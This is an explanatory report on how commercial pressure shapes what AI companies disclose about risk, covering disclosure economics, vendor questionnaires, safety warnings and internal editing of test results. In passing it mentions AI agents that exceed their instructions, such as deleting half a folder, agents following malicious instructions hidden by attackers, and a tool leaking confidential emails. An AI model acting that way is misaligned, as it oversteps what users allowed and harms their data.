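# How commercial pressure shapes what AI companies say about risk

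## What AI companies say about risk, and to whom

Risk communication is anything a company says publicly about how its product can fail or do harm. For companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI), it ranges from the small print under a chat window to a chief executive's essay on the dangers of future systems. These companies know far more about their products' failures than their customers do, because they run the tests and read the complaints. They also earn money when people adopt the product, so their statements about risk affect their sales and funding, and in time their reputation and dealings with regulators. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier economic research for the general rule that AI providers have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. The strength of that incentive depends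 on the kind of company and its audience.

### Who sells AI, and what they need from adoption

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to a year behind the state of the art. Frontier labs need adoption to bring in a great deal of revenue. Many are startups with large incomes and enormous losses, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), and they can lose their investors if they don't grow as promised. Other companies' share prices also depend on that growth. AI stocks fell in October 2026 after a report that OpenAI was earning less than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

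An application vendor sells a product built on a model, usually someone else's. Intercom, one of the larger vendors, is a customer-service software company that has renamed itself Fin after its AI agent. (An agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as issuing a refund, as well as answering questions.) Fin advertises more than 12,000 client companies, two million resolved conversations a week and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue. Younger vendors need figures like these for their next funding round. Chang (2026), in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, reported disputes over whether startups clearly separate active business from contracts that have not yet produced sales.

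Investors find risk harder to judge than growth. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A startup that spends half a year reducing its error rate may therefore have less to show investors at its next funding round than one that spends the time signing customers.

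Another category is large firms that resell AI through products people already own. Microsoft adds models from OpenAI, other developers and its own teams to Word, Excel and Outlook, and sells the result as Copilot. It already has the customers, but it needs them to use the AI features and pay extra for them. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that the number of Copilot customers using pay-per-use credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026. Many businesses get AI through such resellers. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counted 98 annual reports in 2025 that named Microsoft as an AI vendor, compared with 38 that named OpenAI. The categories overlap, since Google both trains frontier models and puts them into its own office software.

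### Channels and audiences

A company addresses different people in different places, and a misleading statement costs it more in some of those places than in others.

| Channel | Main audience | Cost of leaving a failure out | Cost of overstating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and product websites | Prospective buyers | Usually none; few people expect an advertisement to list faults | Action by consumer-protection authorities if the claim is specific enough to test, little if it is vague |
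| Sales material and buyers' questionnaires | Purchasing staff | A lost sale, if the buyer presses the point | A contract dispute, if the buyer relied on the claim |
| Model cards and system cards (documents that report a model's or product's tests, limits and risks) | Developers, researchers, journalists, expert buyers | Criticism from researchers | Embarrassment when outsiders repeat the tests |
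| Safety frameworks (policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them) | Governments, policy researchers, the company's own staff | Poor marks from outside reviewers | A public promise that critics can hold the company to |
| Incident reports | Regulators, affected customers | A penalty where the law requires a report; a scandal if someone else reveals the incident | Needless alarm among customers |
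| Contract terms | Customers' lawyers, courts | Liability for a failure that the contract did not exclude | Little, until somebody quotes the disclaimer in public |
| Securities filings | Investors, financial regulators | Liability, if the omission misleads investors | Liability for misstatement |
| Executives' essays and interviews | Politicians, the press, recruits, investors | Usually none | Some loss of credibility, often years later, since forecasts are hard to disprove |

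Microsoft's statements about Copilot differ widely across these channels. Its terms of use for individuals, effective October 2025, said that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and that users should not rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). A technical description of the consumer product, dated August 2026, presented Copilot as a way to get "from idea to finished work" (Microsoft, 2026). Further down, the same document warned that Copilot can fabricate plausible content or misrepresent a good source, and that agents can misread instructions or follow malicious ones hidden by an attacker. Microsoft judged performance by whether the application "performs as users expect" rather than by accuracy, the usual measure. That standard doesn't produce an error rate, and a company could meet it by lowering users' expectations.

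Users who noticed the entertainment clause mocked it online. Microsoft called it legacy language from Copilot's early days as a search companion and promised to change it, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. The clause generally did not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the company licenses separately. Other developers also have disclaimers, though without the word "entertainment". xAI and OpenAI ask users not to treat output as their only source of truth, and Anthropic warns that its model's actions "may not be error free". Such clauses are somewhat candid, but a disclaimer broad enough to cover every failure doesn't help readers judge which failures are likely.

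Buyers who want more information can send the vendor a list of questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, uses a form with 23 open-ended questions, called the AI FactSheet, and keeps the answers in a searchable registry. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed forms and interviewed vendors and officials. Vendors often treated the form as marketing, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. In 21 of the 39 forms, vendors gave no performance results, and in 18 of those 21 they named a measure but gave no number for it. When vendors did give a score, it could come with little detail, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Vendors also had reasons other than marketing for limiting what they disclosed, since the forms were public and they worried about legal exposure and competitors.

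Model cards raise the same worry. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its system's limits gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to its weaknesses, while a rival that says little avoids that exposure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that investors, the media and the public use test results to decide which models are most useful. This is partly why companies publish the results anyway. Safety frameworks have fewer and more critical readers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture, roughly the habits that make staff notice and report danger. Such a low grade does some damage to a company's reputation among specialists but probably loses it few customers.

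Companies rarely volunteer incident reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 harmful AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American securities law does require public disclosure, with liability attached, but only of risks a reasonable investor would think important.

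### Everyday failures and catastrophic risks

A failure mode is a specific, recurring way a system goes wrong. The most familiar one in AI is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Systems also leak data. ITPro reported that a bug let a Copilot summarising tool read confidential emails in users' sent and draft folders despite rules against it. Agents also exceed their instructions, as when a program told to sort a folder deletes half of it. Ordinary customers run into these failures in everyday use, and a careful customer can count them.

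Catastrophic risks are dangers on a far larger scale, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or a very capable system escaping human control. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold for catastrophe from a companion survey of 272 experts, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the years 2025 to 2030. For 18 of these, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual.

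A seller has a motive to play down everyday failures, because a buyer can multiply the error rate by the number of transactions, estimate the cost and compare it with a rival's. Catastrophic risk mostly concerns later and more powerful systems, so discussing it takes little off the value of the current product. A warning that a company's models may soon be dangerous also implies that they are very capable. It may also win the company a hearing from governments and a reputation for responsibility.

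This motive does not affect whether the warning is true, and the survey shows that many people with nothing to sell share the concern. Not every seller has the motive, either. A customer-service startup gains nothing by discussing human extinction, and a firm that sells office software to cautious businesses could lose sales by doing so.

The public documents of large listed companies support only part of this account. Saeri and colleagues searched them for acknowledgements of the 24 risks and found none from 32 of the world's 100 largest companies. Only 16 of the 100 acknowledged that AI can spread false information by accident, and 18 that it can perform unreliably, which fits the expectation that companies say little about everyday failures. But even fewer acknowledged catastrophic risks such as dangerous capabilities (four companies) and misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the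 goals of its designers or users (two companies). The exception was weapons and cyberattacks, which 35 acknowledged, though that category also includes AI-written malware. Among the 13 companies that build general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. If companies talk up catastrophe, they do it elsewhere, in essays and interviews, or they are labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025.

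### Why more trust is not always better

Researchers who study automation want people to rely on a machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes this appropriate reliance, rather than trust itself, as the field's main objective. These researchers therefore reject both raising and lowering trust in AI as the aim of honest risk communication.

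The attitude behind it is usually called calibrated trust. John Lee and Katrina See, who studied automation long before chatbots, defined calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities" (quoted in *From Process to Evidence*, 2026). *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) defines overtrust as confidence that a system does not deserve, which exposes people to preventable harm, and undertrust as the rejection of a safe and reliable system, which deprives them of its benefits. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who had no information about quality used AI too little when most of the available systems were good and too much when many were bad.

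Researchers measure reliance on a tool for a given task by recording how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who accepts everything scores perfectly on correct output and zero on errors, so a survey showing high trust in a product is not evidence that customers use it well. Users should also calibrate their reliance to each task, because a tool may be excellent at one and poor at another.

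For trust to be calibrated, the system's trustworthiness must also *cause* it, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). If a slogan happens to give customers exactly the right level of confidence, their trust isn't calibrated, because they would have felt just as confident in a worse product. Information about failures can connect trust to trustworthiness if people have grounds to believe it, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that a company's own statements are enough. Many of the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret, and outsiders have good reason to be wary of companies that assess themselves.

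### A hypothetical startup with a 4% error rate

A hypothetical company sells online shops an agent that answers customers' questions and gets 4% of them wrong. One shop receives 50,000 questions a month, so it can expect 2,000 wrong answers. The agent is wrong on 1% of the 35,000 questions about orders and deliveries (350 errors) and 11% of the 15,000 about refunds and billing (1,650 errors).

The startup could write "96% accurate" on its **website**, or drop the number and promise "answers your customers can trust". Real pages are similar. Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* displays 99.9% above a line saying that an "industry-low hallucination rate" makes Fin the "safest AI Agent in customer service". Intercom also complains in Fin's buyer's guide, *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy*, that vendors claim low hallucination rates without explaining how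 they measure them. Anthropic, whose model Claude has powered Fin, advertised 95% response accuracy at one of Fin's customers. That is about one wrong answer in twenty, close to the invented startup's rate.

The contract would state that output may contain errors, that the shop must check anything important, that the startup gives no warranty of accuracy, and that the startup's liability is limited to the fees the shop has paid in the past year. It would not give an error rate, so the same terms would apply whether the rate was 4% or 100%.

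In its technical documentation, the startup could report that 4% of the agent's answers were wrong in a test on 5,000 past questions in English, which staff marked by hand. It could add that the error rate was 1% for deliveries and 11% for refunds, and recommend passing refund questions to a person. It should also state that the 4% is a rate per answer, because the rate per conversation can be much higher. If a typical conversation contains five answers and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%.

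The startup would tell **investors** that its error rate has fallen from 9% to 4% in a year while the number of questions has tripled, and that a better underlying model should bring the rate below 2%. It would be presenting the flaw as evidence of progress and a reason to put in more money. The refund problem would probably come up only if an investor asked for the breakdown.

Nobody in this example lies, but a shop owner who read only the website might let the agent handle refunds alone and get 1,650 wrong answers a month. An owner who read only the contract might turn down a tool that gets 99% of delivery questions right. The owner would need the documentation to know to trust the agent with delivery questions but not with refunds.

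## When it pays a seller to admit a flaw

The startup had a breakdown of its errors that would have helped the shop owner, but nothing required the company to publish it. Economists have studied since the 1970s whether a seller gains by disclosing such information voluntarily. Their answer depends mostly on what buyers infer when a seller discloses nothing.

Suppose that many vendors sell customer-service agents to online shops. An agent's quality is its monthly value to a shop in dollars, minus the cost of its mistakes. Quality is spread evenly across agents from $0 to $100. Each vendor knows its own agent's quality, but buyers know only the distribution, and they pay what they expect an agent to be worth. If no vendor discloses anything, buyers expect the average and every vendor gets $50 a month.

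### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of second-hand cars to explain what can go wrong when sellers know more than buyers. An owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers will then pay less, and more owners decide not to sell.

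Akerlof's numerical example applies to the agents if we also assume that a vendor won't sell for less than its agent's quality and that buyers value each agent at one and a half times its quality. At a price of $60, only vendors with quality up to 60 sell. Their average quality is 30, which is worth $45 to buyers, so nobody pays $60. At $45, the average falls to 22.5, worth about $34. At any price p, the agents on offer are worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, on average, so no trade takes place, although every sale would have benefited both sides. Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

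Software vendors have less reason to withdraw from the market, because another copy of a finished program costs them little. The rest of this section therefore assumes that every vendor sells and that buyers value an agent at exactly its quality. Hidden quality then does harm by affecting what vendors choose to build. Akerlof argued that when buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A vendor that spends six months cutting its agent's refund errors shares the benefit with rivals that did nothing. Erlei and colleagues built their simulated AI market on this argument, and security researchers have applied it to their own industry's products.

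### Unraveling

In Akerlof's model, sellers had no way to prove the quality of their goods. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, assumed that sellers could prove it and got nearly the opposite result. In his example, a seller offers a box that holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

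The same thing happens to the agents, one step at a time. When no vendor discloses quality, buyers pay $50 for any agent. A vendor with quality 80 can prove it and charge $80, and every other vendor above 50 also gains by disclosing. The vendors still silent now average 25, so buyers pay them $25, and those between 25 and 50 disclose too. The price of an undisclosed agent falls to $12.50, then to $6.25. At any price p, vendors above p disclose and the rest average p/2, so the process stops only at zero. Economists call this unraveling. Sellers reveal their quality because buyers read silence as bad news. A vendor whose agent is worth 12 admits it, since buyers would otherwise assume something worse.

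In the same year Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always get the product's true value by revealing everything, so he never accepts less. Since buyers' estimates are right on average and never too low, they can't be too high either, so nothing relevant stays hidden.

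Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a monopolist selling to customers who have never bought from him before and never will again. He found that even this seller can't mislead rational buyers. If Grossman is right, a law against lying is enough, and forcing companies to disclose adds nothing.

However, the result depends on strong assumptions. The vendor must know its quality and be able to prove it at no cost, and every buyer must notice when the vendor stays silent and draw the right conclusion. Buyers must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", a requirement Milgrom described as extreme.

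### When disclosure costs money

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops partway if disclosure has a cost. Suppose disclosing costs a vendor c dollars a month for each customer. Vendors below some quality t stay silent, and buyers, knowing this, pay them the average for that group, t/2. A vendor at t must earn the same from disclosing, t − c, as from staying silent, t/2, so t = 2c.

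If disclosing costs $10, vendors with quality below 20 stay silent and receive $10 each. A vendor with quality 15, for example, would net only $5 by disclosing. Buyers correctly expect silent vendors to average 10, but they can't tell a vendor with quality 3 from one with quality 19. If disclosing costs $50 or more, no vendor discloses.

For an AI company, the cost may be an outside evaluator's fee or the time lawyers spend vetting the statement. It may also be the use that rivals and plaintiffs can make of the information. Vendors interviewed by Kuehnert and colleagues raised both worries. Such costs can fall over time. Zhu, presenting Verrecchia's model, points out that a lower cost lowers the threshold for disclosure, which could help explain why some companies report their accounts late. A vendor might likewise describe a product's weakness freely once it has replaced that product.

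More precise information, by contrast, lowers the threshold for disclosure because a firm loses more by withholding it, according to a later result of Verrecchia's that Richarson (2001) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*. A vendor with a careful test on 5,000 questions should therefore lose more by staying silent than one with a rough impression from a pilot project.

### When some buyers don't notice silence

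Suppose disclosure is free again, but a share n of buyers assume a silent vendor is of average quality and pay $50. The other buyers work out that silent vendors average t/2 and pay that. A silent vendor selling to both groups earns an average of 50n + (1 − n)t/2 per customer. At the threshold this equals t, so t = 100n/(1 + n).

If a quarter of buyers are trusting in this way, vendors below 20 stay silent, because silence earns them an average of $20 per buyer, with wary buyers paying $10 and trusting ones $50. The trusting buyers overpay by $40 on average for agents worth about $10. Even if every buyer were trusting, the threshold would be only 50, because vendors of above-average quality would still want to prove their quality.

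*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people treat silence as bad news, as unraveling requires. In its laboratory game, a sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs, to compare the players' actions with their expectations.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information, so n in the formula was above zero.

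Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback", a qualification that matters for AI. People may become warier if they repeatedly learn what a sender withheld. A shop owner gets that feedback only if somebody checks the agent's answers, and a customer who receives a wrong answer about a refund may never find out. The experiment also used a far simpler message than an AI company's website, so it is better evidence that this excess trust exists than of how large it is in any market.

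### When some vendors have no result

Milgrom suggested a further extension, in which buyers cannot tell how much the seller knows. Ronald Dye worked out a model of this kind in 1985. Suppose a share u of vendors has no test result, and these vendors cannot prove that they are untested. Vendors with bad results can then stay silent, because buyers cannot distinguish them from untested vendors.

The silent group contains all the untested vendors, whose average quality is 50, and the tested vendors below t, whose average is t/2. Buyers pay the average of the mixture:

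price of silence = [50u + (1 − u)(t/100)(t/2)] / [u + (1 − u)(t/100)]

A vendor whose result is exactly t earns the same by disclosing it or staying silent, so the price buyers pay silent vendors must equal t. This gives t = 100√u/(1 + √u), which is about 33 when u = 0.25. Suppose there are twelve vendors. Three have no result and average 50. Of the nine with results, three fall below 33 and average about 17, so they stay silent too. The six silent vendors average 33, which is what buyers pay them.

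A few untested vendors give a lot of cover. The table compares them with the same share of trusting buyers.

| Share | Vendors stay silent below this quality if that share of **buyers** reads silence as average | Vendors stay silent below this quality if that share of **vendors** has no result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9 |
| 5% | 5 | 18 |
| 10% | 9 | 24 |
| 25% | 20 | 33 |
| 50% | 33 | 41 |

In the AI FactSheets from the previous section, vendors often named a measure but gave no number. An official reading such a form cannot tell whether the vendor withheld a bad score or had no score to report, and vendors with bad scores benefit from that doubt.

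### Choosing not to test

So far we have assumed that some vendors go untested by accident. If vendors can choose whether to test, their decision depends on whether they can keep a bad result private.

Suppose it can, and that u is 0.25 as before. An untested vendor earns $33. If it tests in private, it has a two-thirds chance of a result above 33, worth $67 on average, and otherwise it says nothing and still earns $33. Testing raises its expected revenue to about $56, so it should run any test that costs less than $22. Voluntary disclosure encourages this vendor to test often and publish only the good results.

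If a law requires vendors to publish whatever they find, buyers infer that a silent vendor hasn't tested, and they pay it $50. A vendor that tests also earns $50 on average, minus the cost of the test, so it prefers not to test. Fear that a lawsuit will expose old test reports discourages testing in much the same way. A vendor that already suspects a poor result has a reason to avoid testing with or without such a law, because it would waste the fee even if it could hide the result, and would also lose sales if it couldn't.

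The arithmetic leaves out the best reason to test, which is that a company can fix the flaws it finds. A startup that discovers an 11% error rate on refunds can send refund questions to a person. This reason is strongest for flaws that are cheap to repair. If a flaw comes from a model the vendor bought from someone else, testing may create a liability without giving the vendor a way to fix the flaw. A rule that requires disclosure but not testing could therefore discourage testing and leave everyone knowing less.

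### Shrouding

Competition can fail to fix this, even though a rival could build a reputation by telling customers what the others leave out. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows how. It uses the term "shrouding" for when a firm hides something about its product that it could reveal at almost no cost. Printer makers, for example, advertise cheap printers but say little about the price of ink. The paper cites a finding that only 3% of owners say they knew the printing cost when they bought their printer.

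Gabaix and Laibson's main example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which in the example cost Hilton nothing to provide. Competition therefore pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. An invented rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras for free, and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton's charges. The guests who learn from these advertisements still book at Hilton for $80, but they avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to $10. Because their total of $90 is still less than Transparent's $100, the advertisements win Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

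The trick works only if enough customers are inattentive. If a share α of guests buys the extras, competition sets the room price at 100 − 20α. An informed guest pays that price and bears $10 of inconvenience to avoid the extras, which together come to less than Transparent's $100 when α is above one half. In general, shrouding can persist when the inattentive share exceeds the dollar value of the inconvenience divided by the price of the extras.

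AI products fit the model when the vendor earns money from the hidden attribute. If an agent needs three attempts at a task, a vendor that bills by usage may charge for all three, while an informed customer can write tighter instructions and still enjoy the low entry price. When an agent wrongly pays a refund, however, the shop loses the money and the vendor doesn't collect it. Inattentive customers therefore aren't subsidising the agent's price, and a candid rival with a better product is more likely to win the business. Part of the curse remains, because a vendor that explains how agents fail on refunds, and advises shops to pass those questions to a person, also teaches its rivals' customers to use the rivals' products safely.

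Gabaix and Laibson expect the shrouding of any particular fee to decline as customers learn, but they also expect new inattentive customers and new shrouding techniques to replace the old. That replacement could be quick in a market where products change several times a year.

### Claims that buyers cannot check

Grossman contrasted his apples, which are easy to count, with a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", a statement too vague for anyone to verify. Many statements about AI are closer to the doctor's. Even when a vendor reports an accuracy score from its own tests, the buyer doesn't know which questions the vendor asked or who marked the answers. Erlei and colleagues note that users often can't verify an AI system's quality even after they have used it. If false claims carry no penalty, a vendor with quality 30 can claim 90 as easily as one with quality 90, so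 sensible buyers ignore both claims and the market returns to Akerlof's problem.

Selective reporting is a subtler problem, because every published number may be true. Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few of a seller's results, and found that the seller reports the most favourable ones. Buyers who understand this assume that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. A company that publishes six of its forty benchmark scores should therefore get little credit for the other thirty-four, but buyers can reason this way only if they know that there were forty.

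Grossman's own remedy was a warranty. Buyers who can't judge how well a car is built can still see whether it breaks down, so a promise to pay for breakdowns can serve as evidence of quality. He argued that rational buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A vendor that paid a shop $1 for every wrong answer would owe $2,000 a month at the startup's 4% error rate and $500 at a rate of 1%, so the promise is cheap only if the product is good. Most of the contracts in the previous section disclaim accuracy altogether, which in Grossman's model would be a strong reason to distrust the vendor. But he assumes that failures depend only on the seller's quality, and an agent's errors also depend on the shop's own documents and on what its customers ask. A careful vendor may refuse a warranty because it can't control these things, but a careless vendor can give the same excuse.

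### New releases and silent rivals

A test result describes one version of a product. Suppose a good test costs a vendor $120 per customer. If the result stays valid for a year, the cost is $10 a month and vendors below 20 stay silent. If a new release makes the result obsolete after three months, the cost is $40 a month and the threshold rises to 80. With a release every two months, no one pays for the test. Frequent releases also give every vendor a plausible reason to have no results yet, which raises u. And a customer who read a vendor's admission in the spring may not learn that the autumn release fixed the flaw.

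The calculations above also assume that a vendor can sell at whatever price its reputation supports. In practice, a shop often compares two agents at similar prices and buys one. Suppose a candid vendor admits that its agent is worth 45, while a rival with an agent worth 30 says nothing. A wary buyer chooses the candid vendor, but a trusting buyer assumes the rival's agent is average, at 50, and chooses the worse agent. The candid vendor then loses the whole sale because the buyer wrongly believes its agent is worth five points less than the rival's. If its agent were worth 60, both buyers would choose it. Comparison shopping therefore does the most harm to honest vendors whose agents are slightly below average.

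The effect of admitting a flaw depends largely on whether buyers think the admission applies to one company or to the whole industry. In Gabaix and Laibson's economic model, buyers learn about all firms from one firm's announcement, so the candid firm is no worse placed than its competitors. Every language model hallucinates to some degree, but buyers who have never heard of hallucination may think the problem is unique to the only vendor that mentions it.

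### Warnings that a competitor can read

Rivals read a company's disclosures too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the case of a frontier lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its AI. If the lab publishes a warning, outsiders can take precautions, such as patching vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also some evidence that the lab is ahead, and a competitor may bring forward its next investment.

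The lab gains a benefit b from warning, but it spends k on validating and editing the report, an expense that varies from case to case. Warning also carries a probability x that the competitor speeds up, in which case the lab loses K. The lab warns if k is below b − Kx. Advanced labs have more to lose, so K is larger for them and they warn less often.

In Ding's numerical illustration, b is 4, the reporting cost k is uniform from 0 to 12, and K is 3 for an advanced lab and 1 for any other. Among labs with dangerous findings, 18% of the advanced ones publish a warning, compared with 28% of the rest. The competitor knows that advanced labs are less likely to warn, so it accelerates after only 61% of warnings. At a reporting cost of 3, for example, a less advanced lab would warn but an advanced lab with the same evidence would not. Among labs with dangerous findings, the silent ones are therefore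 more advanced on average than those that warn, which reverses the usual inference about silence. But the competitor can't tell which silent labs have dangerous findings, and silent labs as a whole are less advanced than those that warn, because most of them found nothing dangerous.

Rewarding labs for warning has mixed effects. When an outside reward raises b from 4 to 7, the shares that warn rise to 33% and 50%, but the competitor now accelerates after every warning. Warnings then raise the chance of an accident by 0.077 percentage points instead of lowering it by 0.024. A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem works better. When Ding adds one alongside public warnings and keeps b at 4, the competitor accelerates after only 8% of the public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the channel. Ding chose these figures to illustrate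 the model rather than estimating them from data, so only the directions of the effects apply to real labs.

In this model, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely if the lab gets no outside reward for them. The lab is exposed to the same accident as everyone else, and it would not accept the drawbacks of warning unless the precautions reduced the danger more than a faster competitor increased it. Ding lists publicity among the things that can change this result. If a warning also brings the lab attention, the lab may publish it even when the precautions alone would not justify doing so.

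Real announcements also reveal more than the warnings in the model, which certify the hazard but contain no performance figures. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it also published summaries of the system's benchmark results, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning. News of progress can also discourage competitors from investing instead of spurring them on. Ding notes that this happens when the lab's lead is too large to catch, which gives an advanced lab a reason to speak.

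## Who decides inside a company what is published

The person at a company who finds a flaw in its product rarely makes the final decision about whether to tell customers. Commercial pressure can therefore change what the company publishes even when nobody involved intends to mislead. The economic models in the previous section leave out this division of roles, because they treat a company as one seller who knows the product's quality and decides what to say about it.

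### From a test result to a sentence

A tester at the hypothetical startup might write, "The agent answers 11% of refund questions incorrectly, so a person should handle refunds." A lawyer could object that a customer who loses money will use this sentence in court to prove that the startup knew about the errors. The product manager might add that next month's release should fix most of them, and someone in communications might ask why the company should publish a figure that its rivals don't. After their edits, the sentence reads, "Accuracy may vary by type of question." It is still true, and each colleague had an ordinary professional reason for the change, but the shop owner can no longer tell which questions to keep away from the agent.

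Outsiders can seldom trace such changes in real documents, because companies rarely publish drafts or name the people who altered them. Anthropic has at least described its procedure for one kind of document. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the catastrophic risks of its models every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and separate internal reviewers look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, only after approving the report.

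Lawyers, communications staff and product managers have no stated role in this procedure, but they could plausibly influence the redactions. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law or to protect privacy, public safety or intellectual property, which includes "other confidential business information". The list is explicitly open-ended, and a company could describe many embarrassing facts as confidential business information.

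Anthropic limits this discretion in two ways. It promises to show the unredacted report to staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version misled readers. It also promises an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each declare that the omissions are that serious. The reviewers see a nearly complete copy and may publish their criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These rules cover only catastrophic risks, so they don't apply to a web page advertising 95% accuracy.

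### How a launch date limits everyone

Testers can report only the risks they have time to find. Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In an article on the departure of safety staff, Fortune (2024) quoted Jan Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of a team working on the control of future systems.

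A short test can miss a serious failure. Suppose one answer in a thousand from the startup's agent reveals another customer's details. If staff check 5,000 answers, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one leak (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). If the launch date leaves time for only 1,000, the chance falls to 63%. In the remaining 37% of cases, the company truthfully reports that its tests found no leaks.

Less time also makes the known failures easier to leave out. About 300 of those 1,000 questions would concern refunds, so the margin of error on the 11% figure would be about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in the full test. A product manager could then argue in good faith that the number is too uncertain to publish.

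A deadline in a safety policy can lead to rushed testing. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days past its policy's three-month limit, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The longer interval gives testers more time, but it also allows more development between full assessments.

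### Telling suppression from editing

A finding may be missing from a publication because a manager suppressed it to protect sales, an editor cut it for length, a security specialist removed details that would help an attacker, or a reviewer thought the method was weak. These omissions look the same to a reader, so outsiders need evidence about how the decision was made.

The most useful evidence would show whether a company holds welcome and unwelcome results to the same standard. Suppose it completes 40 equally careful studies, 20 with results it likes and 20 with results it doesn't, and publishes 16 of the first group and six of the second. Concern for quality can't explain that gap. But readers see only the 22 published studies, so they can't calculate the publication rate for either group. A public list of studies, made before the results were known, would supply the missing totals.

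An objection to a method is more believable if the reviewer raised it before seeing the result. Readers can also judge an objection better if they know whether the objector was responsible for sales, whether the researchers could publish the work elsewhere, and whether anyone independent saw the full version. Confidentiality is a stronger defence when the company withholds a detail but still reports the conclusion, for example by saying that its model helps with a dangerous task without printing the instructions.

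### OpenAI's terms for people who left

OpenAI's exit agreements came closer to plain suppression. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Employees who refused to sign or later broke the promise risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade employees to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign although his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

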